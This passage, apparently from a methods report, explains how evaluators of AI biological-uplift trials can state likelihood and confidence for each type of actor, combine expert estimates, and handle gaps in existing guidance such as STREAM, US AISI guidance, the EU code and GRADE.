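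The corrected version is several times as long as the flawed one, and many readers will see only a headline. The headline "AI models highly likely helped novices with harmless laboratory tasks in 2025" would be fair, because it is true even though it leaves out a lot.

The confidence rating covers only what happened in the trial. If the evaluator had also judged current models, that judgment would have needed its own rating, probably a low one. A single rating for both would have been too low for the trial result or too high for the judgment about current models.

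### Skilled groups and states

A result for novices may not apply to other actors. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but this does not show that experts would gain as much as novices. The participants' average experience score was about 5 out of 30, and the researchers had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so they were comparing novices with slightly more experienced novices.

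For trained scientists, the evidence supports a narrower judgment. In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with its newest model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was complete. An evaluator could write:

> The model improved the written plans of biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. We have low confidence in the size of the improvement because the groups had twelve and six members. We make no judgment about whether these biologists would succeed more often in a laboratory, because nobody carried out the plans.

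For states, there is no comparison of the same people with and without AI, so the evaluator should say so directly:

> We make no judgment about how much the model would help a state. The people tested had no weapons expertise, and we have no measurement of what a state could achieve without the model. The uplift could be negligible or large.

The last sentence is needed because readers often take silence as reassurance. A blank cell, a dash or "no evidence of uplift" would suggest that someone had looked and found nothing. In a table, the evaluator can instead write "not assessed", "assessed, but too little evidence to judge" or "judgment withheld for security reasons". "Unlikely" would be wrong in all three cases because it expresses a probability of about 25–35%.

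Officials still have to plan for hostile states, so they might fairly complain that "no judgment" doesn't help them. The evaluator can ask experts for estimates, as long as readers can tell that the estimates come from opinion and not from the trial.

Separate judgments for each actor can also lead to false precision. With three actor types, five attack stages and two baselines, there are 30 possible judgments, and most would be guesses. An evaluator should write only those that somebody needs for a decision, and should group actors together when the evidence doesn't show a difference between them. Rounding also helps. The corrected version uses "about 85%" instead of 85.5% because the half point would not change anyone's decision.

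### Gathering and combining experts' estimates

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a mix of scientific and security experts, and suggests structured methods such as Delphi, in which each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. An organiser then shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts revise their own. They answer privately so that they don't follow the most senior or most confident person.

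The question needs to be worded as carefully as the final judgment. People asked "Will AI help novices?" would interpret the question in several different ways. A better question would be "If Active Site repeated its trial with today's best models, what is the chance that the AI group's success rate on the core tasks would be at least ten percentage points higher than the internet group's?" Everyone would then be estimating the same thing, and repeating the trial would show whose estimate was closest.

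Suppose six experts give final answers of 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 40% and 60%. There are several ways to combine them.

| Method | Result | PHIA term |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Remote chance |
| Geometric mean of the odds | about 9% | None (falls in a gap) |
| Mean | 19% | Highly unlikely |

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest answers are. If the last expert had said 99% instead of 60%, the median would still be 5%, while the mean would rise to about 26%. The median is therefore a good choice if one expert may have misunderstood the question. The mean is better for a decision if each expert is equally likely to be right, because it gives full weight to the possibility that the minority who gave high estimates are correct. The organiser should choose between them before seeing the answers, since the choice can change the likelihood term.

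No single figure describes this group well, because none of the experts gave an answer near 19%. The evaluator should add a sentence such as "Four of the six experts put the chance at 5% or less, and two put it at 40% or more." The experts' reasons matter as much as their numbers, because they show whether more testing could help settle the disagreement. If the two worried experts think that current models no longer make the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, someone can test the models for those mistakes. If they disagree with the others about how quickly novices learn, testing the models again won't help.

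Agreement among experts can also mislead, because six people who have read the same trial are not six independent sources. The range of their answers is also not a credible interval. One remedy, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is to ask experts some questions whose answers the organisers already know and give more weight to the experts who do well. Finished but unpublished uplift trials would be an ideal source of these questions, but there are too few of them, so weighting experts equally is a sensible default.

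### What existing guidance leaves out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed of the existing standards for reporting these tests. It has 28 criteria, and a reviewer scores each one as a full point, half a point or zero. Developers must describe the actor, the human baseline and the statistical uncertainty. They must also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three model reports published before the standard, so outsiders can use it to assess reports from developers who never adopted it.

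But the standard is mainly for question-and-answer tests, and its creators caution that it isn't sufficient for uplift studies. None of the 28 criteria calls for a likelihood term or a confidence rating. In the standard's example of a good conclusion, the developer places its model in a "Medium Risk" category without giving a probability. A developer could also get full marks for a badly designed test, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting.

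The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is stronger on uplift studies. It recommends recruiting enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and looking especially closely at the best performers, who may be dangerous even when the average gain is small. However, it doesn't define a scale of likelihood terms, so two developers could follow it and mean different things by "unlikely". NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains that the guidance is also voluntary.

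The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in the real world, partly because attackers may later learn new ways to misuse the model. The margin should be larger when the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain. This is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, but the evaluator should not build the margin into the estimate. If the evaluator raises the probability to be cautious and the manager then adds a margin, they will have counted the same worry twice without knowing it.

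Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should estimate the probability and severity of major risks and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also describe the conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold, which covers part of step 8. But they may give an estimate in numbers or in words, and "moderate" alone is acceptable. The code doesn't set a common scale for these words or require a separate estimate for each type of attacker.

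Medicine's GRADE system, which reviewers use to rate evidence about treatments, is the best model for step 7. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, selective publication, or indirectness, where the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those of interest. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

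Under GRADE, the Active Site result would start at "high". It would probably fall to "moderate" as evidence about the novices in the trial, because the interval runs from a loss to a large gain. It would fall to "low" or "very low" as evidence about real attackers with current models, because that evidence is indirect. Reports of operations that developers have detected would start at "low". A reader who disagreed with a rating could see which deduction to dispute.

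GRADE's wording, however, doesn't suit uplift judgments. GRADE guidance recommends "probably" for a finding with moderate certainty and "may" for one with low certainty. On the PHIA yardstick, "probable" means a 55–75% chance. An evaluator who used both would use the same word for likelihood and for confidence, so it is better to borrow GRADE's reasons but not its wording.

A judgment for each actor can reveal information that attackers could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The public version could still give the actor type, the general outcome, the likelihood and the confidence rating. Publishing a comparison of the stages at which AI helps most is harder to justify, since it could show an attacker where to start, so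 the evaluator should withhold the comparison and disclose that it has done so.
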